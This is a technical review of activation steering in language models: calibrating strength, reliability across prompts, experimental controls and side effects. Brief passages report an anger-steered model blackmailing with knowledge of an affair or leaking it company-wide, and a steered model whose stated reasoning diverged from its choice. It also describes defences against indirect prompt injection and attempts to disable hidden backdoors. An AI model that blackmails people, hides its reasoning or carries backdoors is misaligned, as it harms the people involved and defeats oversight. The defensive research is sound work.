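A behaviour of a much larger model rises and falls in a similar way to "Hello". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over these stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They give steering strength relative to the typical length of the residual stream, so at a strength of 0.5 the added vector is half that length.

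The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and steered it at that strength while it read about some of them. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If the model had previously chosen an activity half the time, these changes would mean choosing it about 77% and 15% of the time, respectively.

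In a test where the model could use knowledge of an affair for blackmail, moderate steering towards anger made blackmail more common. At high strength, The Decoder reports, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which gave away its leverage. The blackmail rate therefore fell even though the model was behaving more angrily, and someone who monitored only that rate could mistake the fall for an improvement. Similarly, as the strength of proxy tuning increased, truthfulness rose throughout while informativeness peaked early.

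A negative strength should reduce a behaviour, but the reduction is often smaller than the increase from an equal positive strength. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered a model towards altruism in games about sharing money. Ratings of its altruism rose mostly between strengths of 0 and 3, and the model also gave away more money. Negative strengths had weaker and more variable effects. At large strengths of either sign, the model's stated reasoning sometimes did not match its choice.

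A behaviour's frequency before steering can explain some of this asymmetry. If a behaviour occurs 2% of the time, adding 2 to its log-odds raises it to 13%, while subtracting 2 lowers it to 0.3%. The changes are equal in log-odds, but only the increase is easy to see in a sample of a hundred replies. For a behaviour that starts out common, the decrease should be easier to see.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found that pattern and some results that starting levels can't explain. He built difference-of-means vectors for four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behavior, he chose one negative and one positive strength that kept the loss of accuracy within a set limit. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored replies to 24 open-ended prompts per behavior on a scale from 0 to 4, without knowing which replies came from a steered model.

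| Behavior | Negative strength | No steering | Positive strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose and fell as intended, but it fell by about twice as much as it rose. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it. Hallucination increased in both directions, so steering against it made the replies less accurate. A sizable push in any direction might make a model more prone to error. Raj's random-direction controls can't confirm or rule this out, because he ran them only on multiple-choice questions.

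On those questions, the vectors' effect changed much more steadily with steering strength. Across the seven behaviors studied, they raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12 percentage points. The hallucination vectors also shifted TruthfulQA answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. Multiple-choice scoring makes steady curves more likely because it compares the logits of two fixed answers and ignores every other token. If each logit changes linearly with α, the log-odds between the two answers also change linearly, so they cannot reverse direction. In free text, the model can also write something that is neither of the two answers, as Claude did when it emailed the whole company.

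## Setting the strength to obtain a requested amount

A user usually knows how much of a behaviour she wants, such as replies that score 40 out of 100 for sycophancy, and needs to find the α that will produce it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that, in practice, people choose α by ad hoc tuning. A strength-response curve shows the effect of each α, so a more careful user can measure the curve for one behaviour in one model and then look up the α that gives the score she wants.

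### Why α has no behavioural unit

Steering strength measures a distance inside the model. The same distance can produce different amounts of behaviour depending on the model, the layer, the trait and which tokens the program steers.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, rescaled their vectors so that at α = 1 the push equals the gap between the average activations for the two kinds of reply. They then steered Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty after a system prompt had told it to hide a mistake. With the same vector at layer 26 and α = 4, honesty averaged 75 out of 100 when they steered every token, but only 38 when they steered just the tokens of the reply. The best α still varied by model and trait. It was 2 for compassion in Llama, and 5 for honesty and 3 for compassion in Qwen3.6-27B.

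Instead of using an α of this kind, some methods rotate activations by a chosen angle or move them to a chosen cosine similarity with the target direction. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) converts between those two settings to compare methods at the same angle. That makes the comparison fairer, but an angle of 30 degrees, like α = 4, doesn't specify how honest the model's output will be.

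### Calibration

To find the strength for a requested amount, a researcher can:

1. Generate replies to a set of calibration questions at a range of strengths.
2. Score the replies and average the scores at each strength.
3. Fit a curve through the averages.
4. Find the strength at which the curve reaches the requested score.
5. Use that strength on new questions and compare the new average with the request.

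Suppose the averages are 10, 30 and 70 at α = 1, 2 and 3. Linear interpolation then gives α = 2.25 for a request of 40. The last step matters because the fit includes chance variation and any peculiarities of the calibration questions. When Zhou and colleagues compared steering with graded prompts in 2024, they simply assigned a control strength to each requested level.

Step 4 is easy only if the trait score never falls as strength increases. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) swept coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence dropped sharply throughout. When the score rises and then falls, two strengths can give the same score, and the lower one gives more coherent text.

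Isotonic regression, a common choice for step 3, finds the closest curve that never falls by averaging neighbouring points that are out of order. This can hide a peak: if the averages at four strengths are 10, 40, 70 and 50, the fitted values are 10, 40, 60 and 60. A request for 65 then appears unreachable, although the third strength exceeded it, and a request for 60 leads to the third strength, which gives 70. It is safer to leave out the strengths beyond the peak before fitting.

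The score can also come from the steered model's own choices instead of a judge model. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which Llama 3.3 70B chooses between a guaranteed 50 units of play money and an even chance of winning n units or nothing. The score is the switching point, the n at which the model takes the gamble half the time. Someone indifferent to risk would switch at 100, and the unsteered model switched at about 125. When two sparse-autoencoder features related to risk were raised to strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, the switch began at about 75. At 0.7 and 0.5, it began at 65 to 70.

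Fan and colleagues also use the switching point as the target when they calibrate the strength of a direction taken from a linear classifier. With a measure like this, a researcher can find the right strength without measuring the whole curve. If she wants a switching point of 80, and one strength gives 90 while a higher one gives 70, she can try the midpoint and keep halving the interval until she gets 80.

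A calibration may not carry over to a different use of the same model. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) examines whether a single ratio can convert the effect of steering in chat into its effect when the model works as an agent. This would work only if the response were linear and proportional to strength, and the paper's fitted curves are inconsistent with this. The paper instead measures the horizontal shift between the curves, which is how much more or less strength the agent needs for the same effect. A ratio of slopes changes with the strength and becomes useless once the behaviour nears its maximum.

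### Persona Dosing

In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out the full procedure on three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B) for seven traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, humour and apathy. The user describes the trait and specifies the average score she wants, from 0 to 100.

They steer with a trained controller instead of a fixed vector. The controller is a small network that takes the current activation h and the trait description c and returns a direction v. It moves the activation in three steps:

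h ← h + (T/3) × v(h, t, c), with t = 0, T/3 and 2T/3

The number T, called flow time, replaces α. At T = 0, nothing changes. The controller computes a new direction after every step, so the activation can follow a curved path, and doubling T does not necessarily double the distance travelled. Each language model has one controller for all seven traits, and the language model's weights stay frozen.

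To get training data, Jin and colleagues instructed each model to show a trait and kept replies that scored at least 50 for it. The controller then learned to make such replies likely without the instruction. The flow time, T, was drawn at random between 0.5 and 2 during training, but the reply to imitate was the same whatever T was. The controller was therefore not trained to produce more of the trait at a longer flow time, and in Llama the relation is very uneven. In calibration, a humour score of 60 required a T of 0.66, while a score of 80 required 2.59.

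Each trait had ten questions for calibration and ten for testing. Jin and colleagues tried 13 flow times from 0 to 3, with ten replies per calibration question at each, or 1,300 replies per trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored the trait and the coherence of each reply separately. The researchers fitted the curves by isotonic regression and requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each trait, a total of 28 requests per model. If a request lay outside the fitted curve's range, they marked it unreachable and did not test it.

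| Model | Reachable requests (of 28) | Reachable, with coherence of at least 75 | Average error on new questions | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 19 | 6.1 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 20 | 6.2 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14 | 13 | 4.7 | 84.3 |

For sycophancy in Qwen, the four requests produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. In all three models, the averages for every trait followed the requested order. The obtained levels were fairly close to the requested ones, whereas graded prompts in free writing produced levels far from those requested.

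Gemma's error is the smallest, but it covers only half of the requests. Jin and colleagues tested no negative flow times, so the controller can only increase a trait and cannot reach scores below the unsteered model's. Optimism therefore had only one reachable target in each model, though in Gemma a maximum score just under 80 also limited the targets.

Low requests were the least accurate in Llama. The average error was 10.2 points for requests of 20 and 3.0 for requests of 80, and four of the six requests for 20 produced only 9 to 11. Much of this error probably comes from the spacing of the calibration points, which were 0.25 apart in flow time, while Llama's sycophancy rose from 9 at T = 0.21 to 81 at T = 0.74. Where the curve bends upward, a straight line between two points lies above it, so the chosen T is too low. A few more calibration points in the steep part would fix this with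 little extra work.

Other misses seem more likely to come from differences between the two sets of questions. Requesting a hallucination score of 20 in Llama gave T = 0.12, which is almost no steering, but the resulting score was still 38. The test questions may have led the model to invent more facts than the other set did.

Calibration also works with an ordinary difference-of-means vector. On three traits in Qwen, the vector could reach 9 of 12 requested amounts, with an average error of 8.2 points. A controller with extra training reached 11, with an average error of 6.2 points, but the two averages cover different sets of requests. On 17 requests that both methods could reach in Llama, ratings from three other judge models showed no clear difference in accuracy, but the judges rated the controller's text 12 to 16 points more coherent.

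The main advantage of the controller therefore seems to be that its text stays readable over a wider range of scores. This advantage was largest for impoliteness in Llama, where the highest score with a coherence of at least 75 was 72.3 for the controller and 1.4 for the vector. For hallucination in Qwen, the controller's highest score was lower than the vector's, at 88.1 compared with 98.7.

Each calibration applies to only one version of one model. A sycophancy score of 40 required T = 0.38 in Llama, 1.11 in Qwen and 0.30 in Gemma. After further training of Qwen's controller, the flow time for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87, so Jin and colleagues measured the calibration curve again.

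### An accurate average can hide inaccurate answers

All of these errors are differences between the requested score and the average score over ten questions, with ten replies to each. A controller would therefore have zero error on a request for 60 even if 60% of replies scored 100 and the rest scored 0, although individual replies would miss the request by an average of 48 points.

Examples from Jin and colleagues show how far single answers can stray from the requested strength. When a user told Llama that smartphones have made people worse at coping with boredom, replies at requested sycophancy levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 scored 15, 83, 86 and 84. The averages over all the test questions were 10, 38, 61 and 78, close to the requested levels. In another example, Qwen answered a question about a fictional processor, and requests for hallucination scores of 40, 60 and 80 produced replies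 that scored 9, 29 and 91. Jin and colleagues picked their examples for readability, so they don't show how common such misses are.

An accurate average may be enough for a researcher comparing groups of simulated people. But a company that sends each customer a single reply needs every reply to be near the requested level, and calibrating the average doesn't ensure that.

### Setting the push separately for each token

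One possible cause of the spread is that a fixed push shifts every activation by the same amount, including those already far along the steering direction. Several methods instead calculate the push from the current activation.

*RAPTOR* (2026) borrows a rule that uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept in the activations. The user chooses a probability, and the program adds just enough of the vector for the probe to report it:

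α = max(0, (target log-odds − current log-odds) / length of the probe's weight vector)

For a target probability of 90%, the log-odds are 2.2. If the current log-odds are −1 and the probe's weight vector has length 2, α is 1.6. If the current log-odds are already 3, α is zero. The user gets the exact probability she asked for, but it is the probe's confidence that the concept is present, which may be only weakly related to how strongly a reader would notice the concept.

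Herbster and colleagues compared a fixed push with two rules of this kind. Both use a boundary that a classifier draws between, for example, honest and dishonest replies, and both leave a token alone if it is already on the honest side. One rule moves every other token to the same target position along the steering direction. The other reflects it across the boundary, so a token far on the wrong side gets a large push and one near the boundary a small one. Here is an example with the boundary at 2:

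| Position before steering | Fixed push of 4 | Target position of 5 | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

These rules still require a choice of strength. For the target rule, the strength is how many standard deviations the target is above the average honest reply. For the mirror rule, it multiplies the push. Herbster and colleagues tested a range of strengths at every layer and chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. The chosen settings were extreme. For honesty, the target was 36 standard deviations above the average, with the standard deviation calculated across whole replies, which vary less than single tokens. The mirror rule placed tokens seven times as far beyond the boundary as they had been short of it.

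The table gives the resulting scores out of 100. The unsteered rows show the model with a system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, and with one that told it to be honest or compassionate.

| | Honesty, Llama 3.3 70B | Compassion, Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty, Qwen3.6-27B | Compassion, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, bad prompt | 24 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
| Fixed push | 75 | 78 | 80 | 71 |
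| Target position | 77 | 75 | 66 | 77 |
| Mirror image | 62 | 71 | 54 | 78 |
| Unsteered, good prompt | 93 | 81 | 94 | 83 |

At its best setting, the fixed push did about as well as the two position-based rules, and better for honesty in Qwen. But it worked over a much narrower range of layers and strengths. Beyond layer 30 in Llama, high strengths made compassionate replies incoherent, and at α = 4 or more the replies grew from about 360 to 1,000 tokens. The wider range of the position-based rules is useful to anyone who can't run a full sweep.

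A position-based rule works poorly when its boundary puts text on the wrong side. On Llama, ordinary text unrelated to honesty often fell on the dishonest side, so the program steered it too. With the target rule for honesty, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, dropped from 82.2% to 65.8%.

### Weakening the push on aligned or unfamiliar activations

COBRAS, a method that Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, addresses this problem directly. It treats activations as points on a sphere and turns them without changing their length. "Riemannian" refers to the geometry of such curved spaces. The direction of the turn comes from stored examples: the activation moves toward wanted examples and away from unwanted ones, and nearby examples count for more. The size of the turn is

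overall strength × θ × s × g

where θ is the angle between the activation and the wanted direction. The factor s weakens the push when the activation is already aligned:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ × cos θ))

With κ = 5, s is 0.88 when cos θ is −0.2 and 0.12 when cos θ is 0.2. The program recalculates s for every token.

The last factor, g, depends on how similar the prompt is to the stored examples. A mathematics question could point in the "untruthful" direction and get a large s, even though the examples contain nothing like it. The program therefore measures how close the prompt's last activation is to the stored examples and ranks it against a reference set of ordinary prompts for the task. If the cut-off is the 90th percentile, a prompt farther from the examples than 95% of the reference set gets half the push, and one farther than all of them gets none. The value of g stays the same for the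 whole reply.

Dalili and colleagues measured truthfulness multiplied by informativeness on TruthfulQA. COBRAS raised this score from 43.0% to 68.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the best competing method reached 63.5%. Without s, the answers became less informative, and without g, accuracy on unrelated tests fell. They also added a simpler familiarity check to three other steering methods and to COBRAS itself. This kept accuracy on school mathematics and MMLU close to the unsteered model's, but lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. A familiarity check therefore seems worth adding to almost any steering method that must run on all of a model's traffic.

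These rules make the push depend on the activation, but none takes a requested amount of behaviour as input. A user who wants a truthfulness score of 60 still has to calibrate the overall strength against scored replies. A useful experiment would test whether single replies then score closer to the requested value than they do with a fixed push.

### DIRECTER and the number of steered layers

The choice of what to vary also affects how finely a user can adjust the steering. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes DIRECTER, a method that increases a model's attention to its instructions. In an attention step, each earlier token has a key, a vector that helps determine how much weight the token gets. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by a scaling factor.

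This factor gives poor control over steering strength. Kang and Kim measured how far the model's internal representations moved as they raised it, and found that the shift levelled off almost at once, as if the factor only turned the effect on or off. Accuracy barely changed for factors from 10 to 100,000. This is expected from how attention is calculated. If an instruction token has an attention score of 0.1 and the only other token has a score of 0, softmax gives the instruction token 52.5% of the weight. A factor of 10 raises this to 73%, and a factor of 100 raises it to 99.995%, so larger factors can add almost nothing.

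Changing the number of steered layers worked much better. As Kang and Kim steered more layers, starting with the most influential, the internal shift grew smoothly. DIRECTER therefore keeps the factor at 100 and varies the layers at each token. It first steers all the layers and finds the steered model's most probable token. It accepts the steered prediction if the unsteered model gave that token at least half the probability of its own most probable token. For example, if the unsteered model's top token has a probability of 60%, the steered model's top token must have a probability of at least 30% in the unsteered model. If the token fails this test, DIRECTER drops the less influential half of the layers and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the unsteered prediction.

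With this check, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, rose from 77.5% to 81.8%. When Kang and Kim kept the number of layers fixed instead, steering one or two layers helped slightly, but steering more layers made accuracy fall steeply. The internal shift grew steadily over the range in which instruction-following first improved and then collapsed, so measuring the shift cannot replace scoring the replies at each setting.

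## How consistently one setting works

A developer usually won't recalibrate α for every customer or every edit to the system prompt, so one setting has to work on prompts she never tried. Jin and colleagues' examples showed that individual replies can be far from the average even when the average is accurate. Some can move in the wrong direction.

Suppose a researcher steers a model toward one of two answers on six questions, and the unsteered model gives the target answer a probability of 50% on each one.

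| Question | Change in log-odds of the target answer | Probability after steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.8 | 94% |
| 2 | +2.4 | 92% |
| 3 | +2.3 | 91% |
| 4 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 6 | −0.7 | 33% |
| Average | +1.0 | 65% |

She could truthfully report that steering raised the average probability from 50% to 65%, although it fell on half of the questions. Raising α would not help. If the log-odds change in proportion to α, doubling it doubles both the average effect and the three effects in the wrong direction. Most rules that adapt the strength to the activation have the same problem, because they change the size of the push but not its sign.

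### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure how common such inputs are. They used Contrastive Activation Addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of which test for a single trait or attitude. They steered two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they calculated

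propensity = logit of the target answer − logit of the other answer

at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope of that line is the steerability. A slope of 2 means that each unit of α adds 2 to the log-odds of the target answer over the other one, and a negative slope means that the vector works backwards.

Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Some datasets had a single cluster of slopes around a high median. Others, such as one about preferring immediate rewards, had two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

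Random sampling can't explain these results, because Tan and colleagues read the logits directly. However, a vector unrelated to the behaviour would also move about half of the questions the wrong way, so if the share that moves the wrong way is near 50%, the researchers may not have found a direction for the behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that the dataset may have been too small or too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or that one label may cover several distinct behaviours.

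They traced part of the variation to the answer format. They had balanced the data so that the target answer was A as often as B and, where relevant, "Yes" as often as "No". The vectors still worked better for one letter than the other, and the favored letter varied by dataset. This could happen in the invented example if the target answer is B in questions 1 to 3 and A in questions 4 to 6. A push of 1 toward the trait plus a push of 1.5 toward B would then give the averages in the table, 2.5 and −0.5. Balancing the examples cancels the letters when the researcher builds the vector, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector will work equally well for both letters. The format explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

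### Transfer to changed prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts mostly still worked. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The average effect was smaller after the change, especially for Qwen.

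A weak effect under new prompts could mean that the vector transfers badly or that nothing steers well there. To separate the two, Tan and colleagues calculated

relative steerability = slope of the transferred vector / slope of a vector built with the new prompts

If the transferred vector has a slope of 0.6 and a vector built with the new prompts has a slope of 0.8, the relative steerability is 0.75.

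Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of prompts, but the correlation between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), restates this as the stronger claim that vectors generalise best when the model already shows the target behaviour. That would be inconvenient, since people usually steer a model toward something it doesn't already do. But with correlations this weak, a developer can't predict how a particular vector will transfer and has to test it.

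Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two models are a small sample, but the correlation suggests that switching models is unlikely to make a vector work well for a behaviour that is hard to steer.

### Spotting an unreliable vector in advance

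In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked at the examples used to build a steering vector for signs that it would be unreliable. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind at α = 1. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% in the most reliable dataset to 50% in the least reliable.

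One good predictor of how consistently steering works was how closely the individual pairs of examples agree with their average. In Braun and colleagues' data, closer agreement went with larger effects and fewer questions on which steering pushed the answer the wrong way. Researchers have to measure this agreement from the pairs themselves, because different sets of pairs can give the same vector. For example, if the activations in two pairs differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the difference of means is (1, 0), and each pair's difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it. Differences of (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) give the same vector, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with it.

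The other predictor was how well the steering direction separates the two kinds of example. To measure this, the researcher projects all the activations onto the direction and divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the typical spread around them. The two groups hardly overlap at a ratio of 8, but at a ratio of 1, if both follow bell curves, 31% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. A researcher can calculate both measures before steering anything and use them to discard bad candidates with little effort. The evidence for them comes from one old model and multiple-choice questions, so candidates with good scores still need testing.

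Changing the prompts used to collect the activations did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. No format was clearly best, and the resulting vectors steered about equally well on average, even though some were almost at right angles to each other (cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86).

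Using more example pairs makes a steering vector more reproducible but doesn't guarantee that it works reliably. Vectors built from different random samples varied widely with 5 to 30 pairs but were almost identical with 200 to 500 (cosine similarity above 0.99). The main experiment used 250 pairs for each vector, and steering still shifted the model the wrong way on a third of the questions.

### One strength under changed conditions

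Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested steering the way a developer would use it. For each method, they chose the strength that worked best on a separate set of calibration questions and kept it fixed. They altered the test prompts by assigning the model a role, changing the template around the question, or encoding the text in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

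The table gives the average probability of the target answer on questions about hallucination, with vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, role prompt | Steered, new template | Steered, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 59% | 78% | 67% | 72% | 49% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 53% | 60% | 55% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 52% | 53% | 54% | 51% |
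| Gemma 7B | 66% | 80% | 75% | 78% | 49% |

The Base64 results, which look like the most dramatic failure, are probably weak evidence about steering. Ding and colleagues ran the same tests on refusal and with a second method, inference-time intervention (ITI), which other researchers had designed to make models more truthful. In all 16 combinations, the probability under Base64 was between 46% and 51%, about what a model would score by guessing between two answers. Models of this size may have been unable to read the encoded questions. The unsteered model's score on the same questions would show whether steering had stopped working or the model could not read them.

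The role and template changes are more realistic. Across 32 comparisons, the target answer's probability fell in 18 and rose in 13, with changes ranging from −15 to +13 percentage points. These figures also mix the prompt's own effect with a change in the vector's effect. Still, a developer who calibrated the target answer's probability to 83% could get 68% after adding a role, as happened for hallucination with ITI in the smaller Llama.

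Ding and colleagues also turned their measurements into three pass/fail tests. For refusal, none of the eight combinations of model and method passed the test of control under normal conditions, which required a high score, a clear improvement and stability. Four passed the test of general ability. Only Contrastive Activation Addition on Gemma 7B passed the robustness test, which divides the steered score under the worst alteration by the normal steered score. That pass is misleading because Gemma's normal steered score was lower, which left it less room to fall toward the 50% expected from guessing. Gemma's score fell from 58% to 48%, so it kept 83%, while the smaller Llama's fell from 77% to 51%, so it kept only 66% and failed.

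A fixed setting can work well for a narrow purpose. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) used one to protect AI agents from indirect prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes instructions planted in a web page or document for its user's. The method builds a direction from pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the model follows the planted instruction. It keeps the direction only if it passes tests, set in advance, of whether it causes the behaviour and whether it harms the model's abilities. It then subtracts the direction from the activations at every token that a tool returns.

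Across five open models, the steering defence reduced the success rates of attacks held out from development from 21–100% to 0–17%. Ignoring differences in typography, the models kept 93% to 100% of their performance on ordinary tasks, but tasks that required reasoning about the steered text suffered more. The defence was weaker against attacks that changed the details of an otherwise legitimate action, stopping only 13 of 18. Part of the success may come from applying the vector only to tool results, where the developer knows what the model should not do.

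### Questionnaire answers and actions

Most of the experiments on wrong-way effects used multiple-choice questions. A vector that changes a model's answers about a trait may not change what the model does, as Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from risk. They applied each vector at the same layers and strength whether the model was filling in a questionnaire or playing a game.

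One questionnaire covered general personality and the other asked directly about risky activities. In the games, the model decided how many cards to turn over or how many times to pump a balloon, and each further step offered more reward and more risk of loss. Kocielnik and colleagues compared each vector with eight random ones per model. They counted an effect only if it went in the intended direction and differed from the random vectors' average by more than 3.5 standard deviations of the random vectors' effects.

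| Source of the vector | Game tests passed | Questionnaire tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person, or of a general personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Median effect below the threshold |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Vectors built from descriptions made the models call themselves risk-takers but did not make them take more risks, even at strengths up to eight times the main setting. Vectors built from the models' own choices had a very large effect on how they played the games, but a vector from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. These vectors may therefore represent something closer to "turn over more cards" than to a general taste for risk.

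The instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on the games came from wording. One instruction, "Flip as many cards as possible", also pushes the model toward large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such cues and removed them from the vectors. Only 32% of the effect on the games remained, compared with 74% for vectors from the models' own choices. Some of what they removed may have been a legitimate part of the instruction, since taking more risk in this game means turning over more cards.

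Adding a vector that affected the games to the reverse of one that affected the questionnaires also moved reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model steered this way could describe itself as more cautious while gambling more.

A developer who calibrates α on a questionnaire therefore can't assume that the model's actions will change to match. The same doubt applies to the good questionnaire results for graded prompts, because Kocielnik and colleagues saw a similar ordering of their methods when they used prompts instead of vectors. Their study covers only one trait, and its games test single decisions, measured by the probabilities of possible answers, rather than an agent's behavior over a long task.

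### Detecting a state and controlling it

A direction that helps detect something in a model may be useless for changing it. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with "abliterated" in their names. The label means that someone has removed the model's refusal direction, and that person could have added a backdoor at the same time.

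Harabor and colleagues steered along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's earlier work on simple probes for detecting models with hidden bad behaviour, but it did no better than random directions. No single steering setting switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone worried about an unknown backdoor doesn't know its trigger.

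The experiment needed random directions for comparison because steering in any direction can disrupt a backdoor if it is strong enough to disrupt the whole model. A comparison with the unsteered model alone could have made the probe direction look effective. Good separation between two kinds of activation predicted reliable steering in Braun and colleagues' experiments, but it isn't enough by itself, because later layers may make little use of a direction that separates the activations perfectly.

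Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. One likely reason is that a small chance of error at each token adds up over a long reply. A score that counts only the listed answers may also stay high even when the model was more likely to write nonsense than any of them.

### Controls for a steering experiment

A random vector used as a control has to match the steering vector in length, layer, strength and the tokens it acts on. One random vector isn't enough, since it may have an unusually small or large effect. With 19, a useless steering vector has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. Vectors of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts, because activations naturally vary more along some directions than others. Kocielnik and colleagues allowed for this by scaling each vector according to how much the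 activations vary along it. Vectors for unrelated behaviours, like those the UK AI Security Institute used when it steered against test awareness, are a harder comparison and, unlike random vectors, can show whether the effect is specific to the intended behaviour.

Researchers also need three separate sets of prompts: one to build the vector, one to choose the layer and strength, and one for the final test. Tan and colleagues split each dataset 40/10/50 for these purposes. A search over 30 layers and 10 strengths compares 300 settings, and the best one will look good partly by luck. The final set should include some changes of system prompt and format. Researchers should test the unsteered model under each change so that they don't mistake the prompt's effect for the vector's.

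Tests should measure the output that users will see, which is written replies for a chatbot and actions for an agent. Written replies should be scored for quality as well as for the target behaviour. Multiple-choice logits are still useful for finding prompts where steering has the opposite of its intended effect, because they contain no sampling noise. A researcher who generates only one steered and one unsteered written reply per prompt can't tell such an effect from chance.

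Repeating the experiment with several random seeds shows how large that chance variation is. If a behaviour appears in about half of the replies, comparing 100 steered replies with 100 unsteered ones gives a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. New sampling seeds do not cover variation in the vector itself, so the researcher should also rebuild the vector from different training examples, particularly if she has only a few dozen.

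Finally, she should compare the vector with a prompt she has worked on equally hard, using the same questions and scoring. She should include the share of inputs that each method moves the wrong way, since a prompt can also backfire.

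## Side effects, and how the methods compare

A steering vector that makes every reply more formal can still be a bad choice if it also makes the model worse at arithmetic or makes it agree with whatever the user says. A fair comparison between steering and prompting has to measure these side effects as well as the target effect. Researchers who have measured both mostly found that the side effects grow with the target effect.

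### Why a push changes more than its target

One cause of side effects is overlap between directions. A residual stream of 8,192 numbers has room for only 8,192 directions at right angles, and a large model probably represents many more concepts than that. Suppose formality points along (1, 0) and caution along (0.6, 0.8). Adding 2 units of formality then also adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units of caution.

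Strong steering can also push activations outside their usual range. Later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces, without a large vector added to them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) suggests that such states may be "ungrammatical" to the model.

Reversing the vector helps to tell the two causes apart, because a side effect of overlap should reverse too, while activations outside the usual range should do harm in both directions. Both patterns occur. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that weak steering toward some concepts raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MMLU, and that the gain vanished or became a loss when they reversed the vector. In Anthropic's experiments, strong steering lowered accuracy in both directions.

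### Collateral damage and a partial remedy

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* turns overlap into a formula. The method first rescales every activation to length 1. Write h for the activation before steering, x for the activation after it, and f for the direction of some other feature. Steering changes that feature by f · (x − h), and

collateral damage = average of [f · (x − h)]² over all the other features

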